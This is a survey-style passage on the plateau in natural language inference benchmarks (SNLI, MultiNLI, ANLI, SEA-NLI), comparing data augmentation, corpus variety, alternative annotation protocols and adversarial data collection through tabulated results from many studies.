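Another way to add examples is to edit an existing pair just enough to change its label. For example, replacing "outdoors" with "indoors" in "The dogs are outdoors" could turn an entailment into a contradiction. These edited pairs, called counterfactuals, should teach a model which words matter, because the other words stay the same.

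Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit about 1,700 SNLI pairs in this way, which produced a training set of 8,300 pairs including the originals. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman trained RoBERTa-base separately on this set and on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, then tested the resulting models on MultiNLI. The combined set gave no better results than the random samples, although it gave better results than the 1,700 original pairs alone.

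They also counted the distinct words and word sequences in each set.

| | 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs | 8,300 pairs, mostly edited | 1,700 original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Distinct four-word sequences | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

An edited pair repeats most of the original, so it adds less new wording than a fresh pair. Huang and colleagues suggest that the improvement over the 1,700 pairs may come from the wider range of wording. This would support the idea that variety helps a model on other corpora, but the larger set also has more examples. Models trained on the edited set did worse than those trained on either of the other sets when the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" was added to hypotheses, perhaps because the editors had often used negation to create contradictions.

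*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses GPT-5-mini to write counterfactual versions of SNLI pairs and a panel of two models to check them. The aim is to make a small classifier give consistent answers across a pair and its edited versions, rather than to raise accuracy on the ordinary test.

### Learning curves and subsets of SNLI

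If many of the remaining errors involve rare patterns, the learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, should keep rising.

Park's results without generated pairs give the start of such a curve. As the training set grew from 1,500 to 7,500 pairs, BERT's error rate fell from 36.6% to 21.0%, a relative reduction of about 21% per doubling. Between 7,500 pairs and the full corpus, where BERT's error rate is about 9.6%, it fell by an average of about 12% per doubling.

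Two earlier results give different estimates of how much RoBERTa-large would gain from more data of the same kind. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared training on a random third of SNLI with training on all of it, and their results imply that tripling SNLI again, with more than a million new pairs, would add about 0.6 points. Le Bras and colleagues compared a sixth of the data with all of it, and their results imply a gain of about 1.8 points from the same tripling. The lower estimate is probably closer, because it is based on the last part of the learning curve and because the two million pairs that Wu and colleagues generated added only 0.4 points.

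A learning curve can level off even when the corpus is broad. Hosseini and colleagues trained T5 models on between 1,000 and 671,000 GNLI pairs and found almost no difference between 392,000 pairs and the full set. GNLI covers 38 domains, yet its curve levels off at a size somewhat smaller than SNLI's training set.

The kind of example matters as well as the number. Swayamdipta and colleagues sorted SNLI's training pairs by how RoBERTa-large handled them during training. The model consistently labelled some pairs correctly (easy to learn) and others incorrectly (hard to learn), while its confidence in the right label varied widely on another group (ambiguous). Training on only the most ambiguous third gave 92.9% accuracy on the development set, and training on only the hardest third gave 92.6%. Le Bras and colleagues also got 92.6% on that set with the full training data, so the easier pairs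 seem to have been largely unnecessary.

The result for the hardest third is surprising because this group includes clear labelling mistakes. For example, the premise "A group of men in a blue car driving on the track" is labelled as entailing the hypothesis "One woman is driving the blue car," but the label should be contradiction. RoBERTa-large evidently learned the usual meaning of the labels despite such pairs.

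Easy pairs do have some use, though. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022) found that models trained on ambiguous subsets of SNLI did worse when the subsets were small, presumably because a model needs some easy examples to learn the task at all.

These experiments support part of the limited-variation claim. SNLI evidently contains a lot of repetition, but the repetition doesn't seem to lower accuracy.

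### Inoculation by fine-tuning

When a model fails on a challenge set, either its training data lacked the relevant examples or the model can't learn the pattern. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell which is the cause. They fine-tune a trained model on a few challenge examples, then test it again on both the challenge set and the original test set.

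If accuracy on the challenge set rises to the normal level and accuracy on the original test stays the same, the problem was in the training data. If neither changes, the model probably cannot learn the pattern. If accuracy on the original test falls, the two datasets conflict, for example because they contain different label clues.

They applied the method to ESIM and Decomposable Attention, two networks from before BERT, using altered MultiNLI pairs.

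| Change to the pair | Challenge accuracy after extra training | Original accuracy | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Almost normal | Stays high | Training data |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Almost normal | Stays high | Training data |
| Misspelled word in the hypothesis | Little change | Unchanged | Model |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change | Unchanged | Model |
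| Pairs that require arithmetic | Normal | Falls | Conflict between the datasets |

For the first two changes, ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training set, to close more than 90% of the gap. The networks' trouble with irrelevant phrases was therefore due to a lack of such examples in the training data, which was very easy to fix. But adding them didn't noticeably improve accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so their absence had probably lowered accuracy there very little.

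The arithmetic result shows how the method can mislead. ESIM could not plausibly have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that about a third of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than" and that 95% of these were neutral. Three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) raises the same concern about question answering, where a model may learn the challenge set's artifacts from the extra training.

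Researchers could apply inoculation to the SNLI plateau by collecting a few hundred new pairs like those the best models still get wrong. If training on these pairs fixed many of the remaining errors on the SNLI test set, that would strongly support the limited-variation explanation. The new pairs would need carefully checked labels, and the test set would have to exclude disputed pairs.

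## More varied corpora and different writing instructions

A new corpus can broaden both the training and test data, whereas adding training data to SNLI leaves its test set as narrow as before. MultiNLI was the first large corpus to broaden both. Williams and colleagues built it because they thought photo captions limited SNLI to short, simple sentences about concrete scenes, with almost no reasoning about time, belief or possibility. If that narrowness caused the plateau, accuracy on a broader corpus should have kept rising.

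### Ten genres, one procedure

MultiNLI has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Its premises come from ten kinds of English text and speech. Five appear in every part of the corpus, and the other five only in the development and test sets, to test models on kinds of material they were not trained on. The 387 workers who wrote the hypotheses had almost the same task as SNLI's workers.

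The table shows the accuracy of ESIM, trained on SNLI for the first row and on MultiNLI for the others. Agreement is how often an individual annotator's label matched the gold label.

| Source of premises | In training set | Words per premise | Agreement (%) | ESIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI: photo captions | Yes | 14.1 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Fiction | Yes | 14.4 | 89.4 | 73.0 |
| Government documents | Yes | 24.4 | 87.4 | 74.8 |
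| *Slate* magazine | Yes | 21.4 | 87.1 | 67.9 |
| Telephone conversations | Yes | 25.9 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| Travel guides | Yes | 24.9 | 89.9 | 73.7 |
| The 9/11 Commission's report | No | 20.6 | 90.1 | 71.9 |
| Face-to-face conversations | No | 18.1 | 89.5 | 71.2 |
| Fundraising letters | No | 20.0 | 90.1 | 74.7 |
| Books on textiles and child development | No | 25.7 | 88.1 | 71.7 |
| Articles on language for general readers | No | 28.3 | 87.3 | 71.9 |

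Fiction is the most useful MultiNLI genre to compare with SNLI. Its premises are about as short as SNLI's and its annotators agreed slightly more often, yet ESIM's accuracy was 13.7 points lower. Long sentences and unreliable labels therefore can't explain most of the difference between the two corpora. Some of it may be due to MultiNLI's smaller training set, and some to its labels being harder to guess from the hypothesis alone.

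ESIM's average accuracy was 72.1% on the five genres without training data and 72.3% on the others. This small difference is some evidence against the idea that gaps in training data keep scores down, although ESIM had still learned from five other genres. Williams and colleagues also expected missing genres to matter more once models could fit the training genres better.

Models trained on SNLI did much worse on new genres than models trained on MultiNLI. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues trained a simple classifier on one genre at a time, using only 15% of SNLI to keep the training sets similar in size. The classifier trained on SNLI did worse on every MultiNLI genre than one trained on any single MultiNLI genre.

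SNLI's annotators could assume that both sentences described the same photo, but MultiNLI's annotators could not assume this for sentences from government reports or telephone calls. Williams and colleagues were surprised that, after some trial and error with the instructions, agreement was about as high as in SNLI. All five labels matched for 58.2% of the checked pairs, against 58.3% in SNLI, and no label had a majority for 1.8%, against 2.0%.

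### Where the added difficulty came from

Williams and colleagues used a parser and keyword lists to count pairs with features that might make inference difficult. All these features were more common in MultiNLI. The table gives a selection.

| Feature of the pair | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI (%) | ESIM's accuracy on such MultiNLI pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 100 | 72 |
| Pronouns | 34 | 68 | 73 |
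| Quantifiers ("all", "few") | 33 | 63 | 73 |
| Time terms ("today", "then") | 19 | 36 | 71 |
| Negation | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| Modal verbs ("should") | under 1 | 28 | 72 |
| Belief verbs ("know", "think") | under 1 | 19 | 71 |
| Comparatives and superlatives | 3 | 17 | 69 |
| Conditionals ("if") | 4 | 15 | 73 |
| Discourse markers ("however", "despite") | under 1 | 14 | 70 |
| More than 20 words | under 1 | 5 | 76 |

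The last column complicates the original criticism of SNLI. Modal and belief verbs are almost absent from SNLI and common in MultiNLI, but ESIM did about as well on pairs that contain them as on the rest. Removing every pair with a belief verb would raise its accuracy by only about 0.2 points, and removing every pair with a comparative or superlative would raise it by about 0.6. The 14-point difference in accuracy between the corpora must come mostly from something else, such as a wider range of topics or more abstract content.

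However, the presence of a keyword in a pair doesn't show that the correct label depends on it. A pair can contain "think" even though its label depends on the difference between a dog and a cat. ESIM may also have done well on pairs with negation by treating negation as a sign of contradiction, since 48% of those pairs were contradictions.

### How the gap closed

MultiNLI was much harder than SNLI for the models of 2017, but stronger models later closed most of the gap. In the table below, the first three rows come from Williams and colleagues. The BERT scores come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's transfer experiments. The RoBERTa-large scores come from a 2021 comparison by Vania and colleagues, which used half of MultiNLI's development data as a test set. The last row comes from Banerjee and colleagues, who reported their scores in December 2024.

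| Model | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word representations, 2017 | 80.6 | 64.8 | 15.8 |
| Two-way LSTM, 2017 | 81.5 | 66.9 | 14.6 |
| ESIM, 2017 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 14.4 |
| BERT-base, 2018 | 90.4 | 84.0 | 6.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, 2021 comparison | 92.7 | 89.7 | 3.0 |
| UnitedSynT5, 2024 | 94.7 | 92.6 | 2.1 |

The gap also shrank in relative terms. ESIM made about twice as many errors on MultiNLI as on SNLI, while UnitedSynT5 made 1.4 times as many. The largest drop came with BERT, the first pretrained model in the table. Pretraining apparently supplied much of the knowledge of varied English that the older networks lacked.

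Accuracy on MultiNLI then levelled off too. The best score was already about 92% by 2021, according to Saxon and colleagues, and had risen only about half a point, to 92.6%, by December 2024. Vania and colleagues give 92.0% as the human score, and RoBERTa-large scored 2.3 points below that in their comparison. In the item-response analysis, MultiNLI was largely saturated, like SNLI. Hosseini and colleagues noted in 2024 that models had passed the human score.

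No higher score seems to have appeared since, but as with SNLI, few researchers still try to set records on MultiNLI.

MultiNLI's history suggests that variety made the benchmark last longer but didn't prevent a plateau. Accuracy rose by 20 points in four years and then flattened near the human score. The similar pattern of votes suggests a label ceiling close to SNLI's, though five votes per pair are too few to be sure. If the ceilings are that close, the remaining difference of about two points shows roughly how much harder the more varied test still is for the best models. The difference also counts against the limited-variation explanation, because SNLI, the narrower corpus, has the higher score.

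### What counts as variety

This conclusion assumes that MultiNLI is more varied than SNLI. It plainly is by genre, but whether it is more varied in other ways depends on what is measured. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, define diversity as variability along a particular dimension, such as vocabulary, grammar, meaning, topic, genre or dialect, and complain that researchers rarely specify which dimension they mean. GLUE, the set of language tests that includes MultiNLI, is an example of the problem. Its creators said it covered a diverse range of genres, but later critics called it "hardly diverse".

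Even along one dimension, measures can disagree because they capture different components. Nguyen and Ploeger borrow three components from ecology. Richness is the number of kinds, evenness is how equally items are spread among them, and disparity is how much the kinds differ.

Suppose one collection of 100 captions covers ten topics, but 91 of the captions are about dogs and each other topic has one. A second collection covers five topics with 20 captions each. The first is richer and the second is more even. A common way to combine the two components is the effective number of topics,

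D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of captions on topic i. D is about 1.6 for the first collection and exactly 5 for the second. If the five topics in the second collection are dogs, cats, horses, cows and sheep, a collection split equally between tax law, cooking and football would have a lower D but more disparity.

Low richness should make the SNLI test easier, whereas a long tail of rare patterns, which could keep scores down, means high richness and low evenness. Adding data doesn't necessarily help with this. It can't lower richness, but it can lower evenness if most of the new pairs repeat common patterns.

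How similar the two corpora look also depends on the measure. Modal verbs appear in under 1% of SNLI pairs and 28% of MultiNLI pairs, but the hypothesis and premise have many words in common in 29% of SNLI pairs and 30% of MultiNLI pairs. The time terms appear in 19% of SNLI pairs, although Bowman found no reasoning about tense or timelines in the corpus, so counting these words is a poor way to detect that reasoning.

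Measures of meaning usually convert each sentence into a list of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. Nguyen and Ploeger point out that the result depends on the model used for the conversion, which may respond to style as well as meaning. An average similarity also doesn't show what is missing from a dataset. They recommend testing each measure, for example by checking whether it distinguishes between datasets already known to differ.

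### Changing how people write the pairs

MultiNLI used different source texts from SNLI but the same writing task. Its plateau could therefore come from that task, in which workers wrote three short sentences to instructions and fell into habits. Three experiments in 2020 and 2021 changed the task.

*New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) compared four new procedures with MultiNLI's. A pool of 19 professional annotators produced 8,500 training pairs with each procedure, using premises from Wikipedia.

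In the first new procedure, writers saw a whole paragraph instead of a sentence, which should allow more complex inferences. In the second, they edited a copy of the premise. One writer changed "promote" to "demote" to contradict a claim that a viewpoint would promote Deaf people's right to collective space. In the third, they edited a different sentence that resembled the premise. In the fourth, they saw two similar sentences and wrote one statement that was true only of the first and another that was false only of the first.

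Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each set. They tested each model on pairs from the same procedure, on MultiNLI, and on GLUE's expert-written diagnostic pairs, which are scored so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They also trained models on each set before training them on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight harder language tasks. The table leaves out the fourth procedure because it produced no neutral pairs, so its results aren't comparable on most of these tests.

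| 8,500 training pairs from | Same source (%) | MultiNLI (%) | GLUE diagnostic | Hypothesis-only, same source (%) | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI's procedure, new writers | 84.8 | 81.5 | 40.5 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Paragraphs as premises | 78.3 | 78.2 | 31.7 | 48.3 | 70.3 |
| Edited copies of the premise | 82.9 | 79.8 | 35.5 | 40.4 | 69.6 |
| Edited similar sentences | 82.5 | 82.6 | 33.9 | 45.1 | 70.3 |
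| MultiNLI itself, all training genres | 87.5 | 87.5 | 44.6 | 56.8 | 71.0 |
| MultiNLI itself, government documents only | 87.7 | 85.4 | 40.7 | 63.7 | 70.9 |

The new procedures reduced artifacts, as measured by hypothesis-only scores, but didn't produce better training data. All three in the table did worse than the standard procedure on the diagnostic pairs and SuperGLUE. The fourth had the lowest SuperGLUE score of any procedure, 69.2, though this was still above the 67.3 that RoBERTa-large reached without any inference training. The only improvement was on MultiNLI, where editing similar sentences did slightly better than the standard procedure. The order of the experiments should have favoured the new procedures, because many annotators had already received feedback on the standard one.

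The last two rows are a good test of the limited-variation explanation because both samples are the same size and came from the same project. The model trained only on government documents scored as well on its own genre as the other model did on the full mixture. But its narrow training data hurt its accuracy on other language, and it scored 2.1 points lower than the other model on MultiNLI and 3.9 points lower on the diagnostic pairs.

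*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* went further by having workers only label sentence pairs instead of writing them. The researchers searched news text and Wikipedia for similar sentences and paired them automatically. One pair contrasted work that contemporaries criticised as unscientific with work that contemporaries "recognized and admired". For a second method, the researchers took Wikipedia sentences with close equivalents in German, French, Indonesian, Japanese or Czech, and machine-translated those equivalents into English.

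Labelling a ready-made pair cost about half as much as writing a hypothesis, so the same budget bought roughly 6,000 pairs instead of 3,000. But the larger sets were less useful. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on each set and averaged its accuracy over nine tests, including MultiNLI and the new datasets' own tests.

| Training data | Individual label matches gold label (%) | MultiNLI (%) | Average of nine tests (%) |
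|---|---|---|---|
| Written hypotheses, news | 78.7 | 83.1 | 56.6 |
| Written hypotheses, Wikipedia | 76.4 | 54.0 | 53.6 |
| Similar sentences, news | 72.9 | 79.5 | 52.8 |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | 74.1 | 64.7 | 53.8 |
| Translated sentences, Wikipedia | 72.8 | 50.9 | 48.7 |

These numbers are noisy. Written hypotheses gave 83.1% on MultiNLI with news premises and 54.0% with Wikipedia premises, although the procedure was the same. This 29-point difference within one method makes smaller differences between methods hard to trust. The new datasets' own tests had fewer than 240 labelled pairs each, too few to detect small effects.

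Pairs produced by the automatic methods had fewer telltale words such as "never", but word overlap was a much stronger sign of entailment. In the news pairs found by similarity search, the premise and hypothesis shared an average of 47% of their distinct words when the label was entailment, and 22% or 23% otherwise. For written hypotheses, the averages were 24% for entailment and 18% otherwise.

### Linguists guiding the writers

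The third experiment kept the crowd workers but added expert guidance. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) ran three groups of about 30 to 37 writers for five weekly rounds, with premises from *Slate*. Each group produced 3,500 pairs a round. The first group followed the standard procedure. For the second, five linguists studied each round's pairs and set new constraints for the next. The third group had the same constraints and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

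Some constraints banned words that had become clues. By the last round, Parrish and colleagues had banned words including "never", "no", "not" and "always" from false statements. Workers could also earn a bonus of five to ten cents for optional challenges, such as using a relative clause, relying on background knowledge or avoiding every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in the premise. They attempted these challenges for 29% of pairs in the second group and 21% in the third.

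The constraints made the vocabulary in later rounds more varied and weakened the hypothesis-only clues. They also seemed to make the test harder. RoBERTa-large, trained only on MultiNLI, scored as follows on all the checked pairs collected up to that point.

| | After round 1, before any constraints (%) | After round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 84 | 87 |
| Linguists' constraints | 82 | 82 |
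| Constraints and chatroom | 86 | 84 |

The second group's pairs were two points harder than the first group's before the linguists intervened and five points harder by the end. The constraints therefore added about three points of difficulty in that group and five in the chatroom group. Less certain labels may explain some of this increase, since agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.71 with the standard procedure but 0.64 and 0.63 with the constraints.

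Models trained on the constrained pairs did no better on MultiNLI's unfamiliar genres or on ANLI. They did better on some of the HANS pairs where word-overlap shortcuts fail, but the improvement was statistically significant only for a model that had already trained on MultiNLI. Including the linguists' time, each pair cost 31% more than under the standard procedure. Adding the chatroom raised the increase to 59% and had no measurable benefit.

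The three experiments together weaken the objection that accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off because the corpus kept SNLI's writing task. Different instructions can remove artifacts and make a test somewhat harder, but none of those tested reliably produced models that better handled language unlike their training corpus. The experiments can't show where accuracy would level off on a corpus written under different instructions, because the datasets were small and nobody spent years competing on them.

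### SEA-NLI and unfamiliar content

*SEA-NLI*, a more recent corpus from June 2026, varies what a reader has to know. It has 2,160 pairs about eight Southeast Asian countries, each in English and a regional language. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that he bought a bedding item. The answer is contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

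The researchers collected topics such as food, landmarks, clothing and politics from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.2 write the pairs. They kept only pairs that both a simple word-based classifier and DeBERTa-v3, a strong inference model, got wrong. They rewrote the rest and tested them again, up to four rounds in all. Pairs that both models got wrong in the first round form the normal set, and rewritten pairs form the hard set. Native speakers then checked everything and changed 8.9% of the labels.

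The table gives F1 scores for seven of the 17 models. The researchers trained the first two on SNLI and on a translated version of MultiNLI, and gave the others no training examples.

| Model | Normal, English | Normal, regional languages | Hard, English | Hard, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | 69.3 | 69.1 | 44.2 | 52.8 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 71.1 | 74.6 | 44.7 | 56.3 |
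| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 56.5 | 64.0 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.0 | 88.7 | 82.5 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B (adapted to the region) | 88.8 | 89.0 | 80.6 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 77.5 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7 | 90.5 | 74.9 | 81.8 |

Even the strongest models made many errors on the hard set. But the first two models scored low partly because the filter selected pairs that DeBERTa-v3 got wrong, and mDeBERTa-v3 is a multilingual version of that model.

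The researchers mainly blame missing cultural knowledge, but their own prompting experiment only partly supports this. When they gave the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 the name of the culture and a summary of the topic, its English score rose from 87.1 to 91.5 on the normal set but only from 76.5 to 78.2 on the hard set. Lack of topic knowledge was evidently not the main obstacle on the hard set, unless the summaries left out the relevant facts.

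The definition of contradiction may be another obstacle. Of 266 English errors listed for a regional version of Gemma, 145 were contradictions that the model had labelled neutral. In one disputed case, people wear scout uniforms to a Sunday ordination ceremony. The researchers call this a contradiction because such clothing would be highly unusual. But SNLI's instructions asked for statements that were definitely false, so neutral would be a reasonable answer under them.

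Unfamiliar content can evidently make inference difficult again for models that do well on older corpora. But SEA-NLI has no training set, so its scores don't show how high accuracy would rise after training on thousands of similar pairs, which SNLI and MultiNLI provide.

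## Corpora written to defeat current models

In adversarial collection, people deliberately make inference tests harder by writing examples that a current model gets wrong, whereas new topics and new writing instructions made them harder only as a side effect. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known inference corpus of this kind, ANLI. Models that scored over 90% on SNLI scored below 50% on much of ANLI.

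### How people and models produced ANLI

A writer on Mechanical Turk saw a premise of several sentences and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. The model then labelled the pair. If its answer matched the target, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it didn't match, two other people checked the pair. When both agreed with the writer, the pair counted as a real model error, and when only one did, a third person decided. Writers earned a bonus for each confirmed error.

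For example, in one premise a motorcyclist hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary." The writer labeled the pair entailment because lampposts don't normally move, but the model predicted neutral.

After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new pairs to the training data and trained a stronger model for the next round. In rounds 2 and 3 they trained several copies of the model and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

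| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to defeat | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large, several copies | RoBERTa-large, several copies |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
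| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Hypotheses that caused a confirmed error (%) | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |

The training set includes hypotheses that the model labelled correctly. The development and test sets contain only confirmed errors.

### The first scores

| Model and training data | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large: SNLI, MultiNLI (round 1's opponent) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
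| RoBERTa-large: SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa-large: plus FEVER, round 1 (round 2's opponent) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 |
| RoBERTa-large: plus round 2 (round 3's opponent) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 |
| BERT-large: everything | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 |
| XLNet: everything | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |
| RoBERTa-large: everything | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa-large: everything, hypotheses only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 |

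BERT scored zero in round 1 because the test set contained only pairs it had got wrong. This selection also explains the scores below 33%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Even after training on all three rounds, RoBERTa-large beat a version given only the hypothesis by 2.6 points in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3, which is within sampling error on tests this small.

The SNLI column gives direct evidence on whether limited variation explains the plateau. ANLI's 163,000 training pairs have longer premises than SNLI's and cover other genres, yet adding all of them left RoBERTa-large within 0.3 points of its original SNLI score. In a stricter comparison, Nie and colleagues replaced about a sixth of the SNLI and MultiNLI training pairs with the same number of ANLI pairs. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on ANLI's round 1 development set, but only from 93.2% to 93.3% on SNLI's.

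The 92.9% in the table is also higher than the 92.3% that the Stanford NLP Group lists as SNLI's record for 2020. If the higher figure counts, the record rose by only 1.8 points between 2019 and 2024, not 2.8.

### ANLI scores since 2020

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) noted that GPT-3 barely beat guessing on ANLI when it had only a few examples in its prompt. Saxon and colleagues reported 58.3% as the best ANLI accuracy in 2021. The newest scores come from the November 2026 study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who did not train their eight language models on ANLI. The table shows averages over ANLI's three rounds.

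| Model | Year tested | Trained on ANLI | ANLI (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2019 | Yes | 49.7 | 86.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | Yes | 55.7 | 91.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2026 | No | 51.4 | 88.8 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2026 | No | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | No | 57.7 | 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2026 | No | 61.6 | 89.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2026 | No | 63.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2026 | No | 71.4 | 81.5 |
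| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | No | 75.2 | 88.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 2026 | No | 77.9 | 71.8 |

ANLI accuracy therefore hasn't stayed flat. It changed little between 2019 and 2021, but the best of these models now scores almost 20 points above the 2021 figure. It is harder to tell whether accuracy has flattened more recently. GPT-4o, released in 2024, still came third, which might suggest slower progress since then. But Grok 4.7 was the only model that reasoned before answering, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task. A reasoning model trained on ANLI could well score higher.

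Memorised answers probably don't explain the rise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the training text of OLMo 2, an earlier version of OLMo 3, and found the premises of more than 70% of items in rounds 1 and 2, which is unsurprising because the premises come from Wikipedia. But they found only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses, and a model can't memorise an item's label without seeing its hypothesis. The other models' training data could differ.

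### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Three rounds are too few to show the long-term effects of this process. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds, which was feasible because they used only ten premises, all paragraphs from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. They also used only two labels, entailed or not entailed, to avoid disputes over what counts as neutral.

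Three separate groups of crowd workers wrote 550 hypotheses per round. The first group worked without a model. The second tried to defeat a fixed RoBERTa-large model, and the third tried to defeat a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers then checked the labels, and the researchers discarded pairs without strong agreement.

For the final, non-adversarial test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same passages, aiming to cover many kinds of inference, and removed 21 that too many people got wrong. Individual crowd workers scored 93.2% on the rest.

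For the first four rounds, the hypotheses written without a model gave the best training data. Accuracy then levelled off for that group but kept rising for the others. By round 20, the model trained on the third group's data had reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on the first group's data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the first group. The fixed-model group's data gave a result in between. All these differences were statistically significant.

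| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that passed the checks | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Distinct words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis (BLEU) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Words per hypothesis | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
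| ALBERT's accuracy on the expert-written test after training (%) | 83.1 | 84.6 | 85.8 |

The diversity figures compare equal numbers of hypotheses. The last row shows that the data also helped ALBERT, which the writers had never written against, though less than it helped RoBERTa.

This is some of the best evidence that a lack of variety in training data can make accuracy level off. The first group supplied the most hypotheses but produced the weakest model. The third group's hypotheses had about 10% more distinct two-word sequences, but they were also longer, more complex and harder to label without the premise. Any of these differences could have helped.

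The results also depend on the test, which experts designed to cover more than crowd workers usually write, whereas SNLI's test examples come from the same distribution as its training data. The extra variety didn't help on other passages either, since the three models scored about the same as each other on HANS and on MultiNLI. Even with roughly 700 training hypotheses per passage, the best RoBERTa model remained almost nine points below human accuracy.

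### The dispute over adversarial benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to testing models on data written to defeat a current model. Suppose two equally accurate models, A and B, each get 100 of 1,000 pairs wrong, and 20 of those errors are the same. On a test made only of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, and the scores are reversed on a test made only of B's errors. Researchers could therefore reach the top of a leaderboard with a model that is "different without being better".

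ANLI's first scores suggest that examples written to defeat one model lower its score relative to other models. With the same training data, RoBERTa-large scored 6.2 points higher than XLNet in round 1, where writers had tried to defeat BERT. In rounds 2 and 3, where writers had tried to defeat RoBERTa, it scored 1.8 and 3.9 points lower than XLNet.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the problem more widely in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They mostly examined AFLite, the filter that Le Bras and colleagues had used to remove SNLI's predictable pairs. They used each of 18 models to filter SNLI and MultiNLI, then ranked all 18 on each filtered set. The rankings changed a great deal with the choice of filtering model, and a model usually fell several places on a test it had helped to filter. With the strongest filtering models,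 every model scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few pairs could change the order.

Stronger filters also left more pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed, so the resulting tests compare models largely on disputed labels. For ANLI, Phang and colleagues found only that RoBERTa-large did much worse than guessing in rounds 2 and 3. They drew no firm conclusion about human-written adversarial tests because so few such corpora existed.

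Adversarial selection also removes any kind of inference the opposing model has already mastered, although, as Bowman and Dahl point out, a good test of the whole task should include it. They would rather improve ordinary tests with better labels, harder examples and many more of them. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars. They do see a role for occasional contests in which people try to defeat several systems and organisers compare how hard each one is to defeat.

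Kiela and colleagues, whose Dynabench platform lets people write examples to defeat live models, accept several of these criticisms. They call unnatural data a real risk and recommend testing models on both adversarial and ordinary examples. They would also keep using the older rounds, so that a model can't improve on the newest examples by getting worse at earlier ones.

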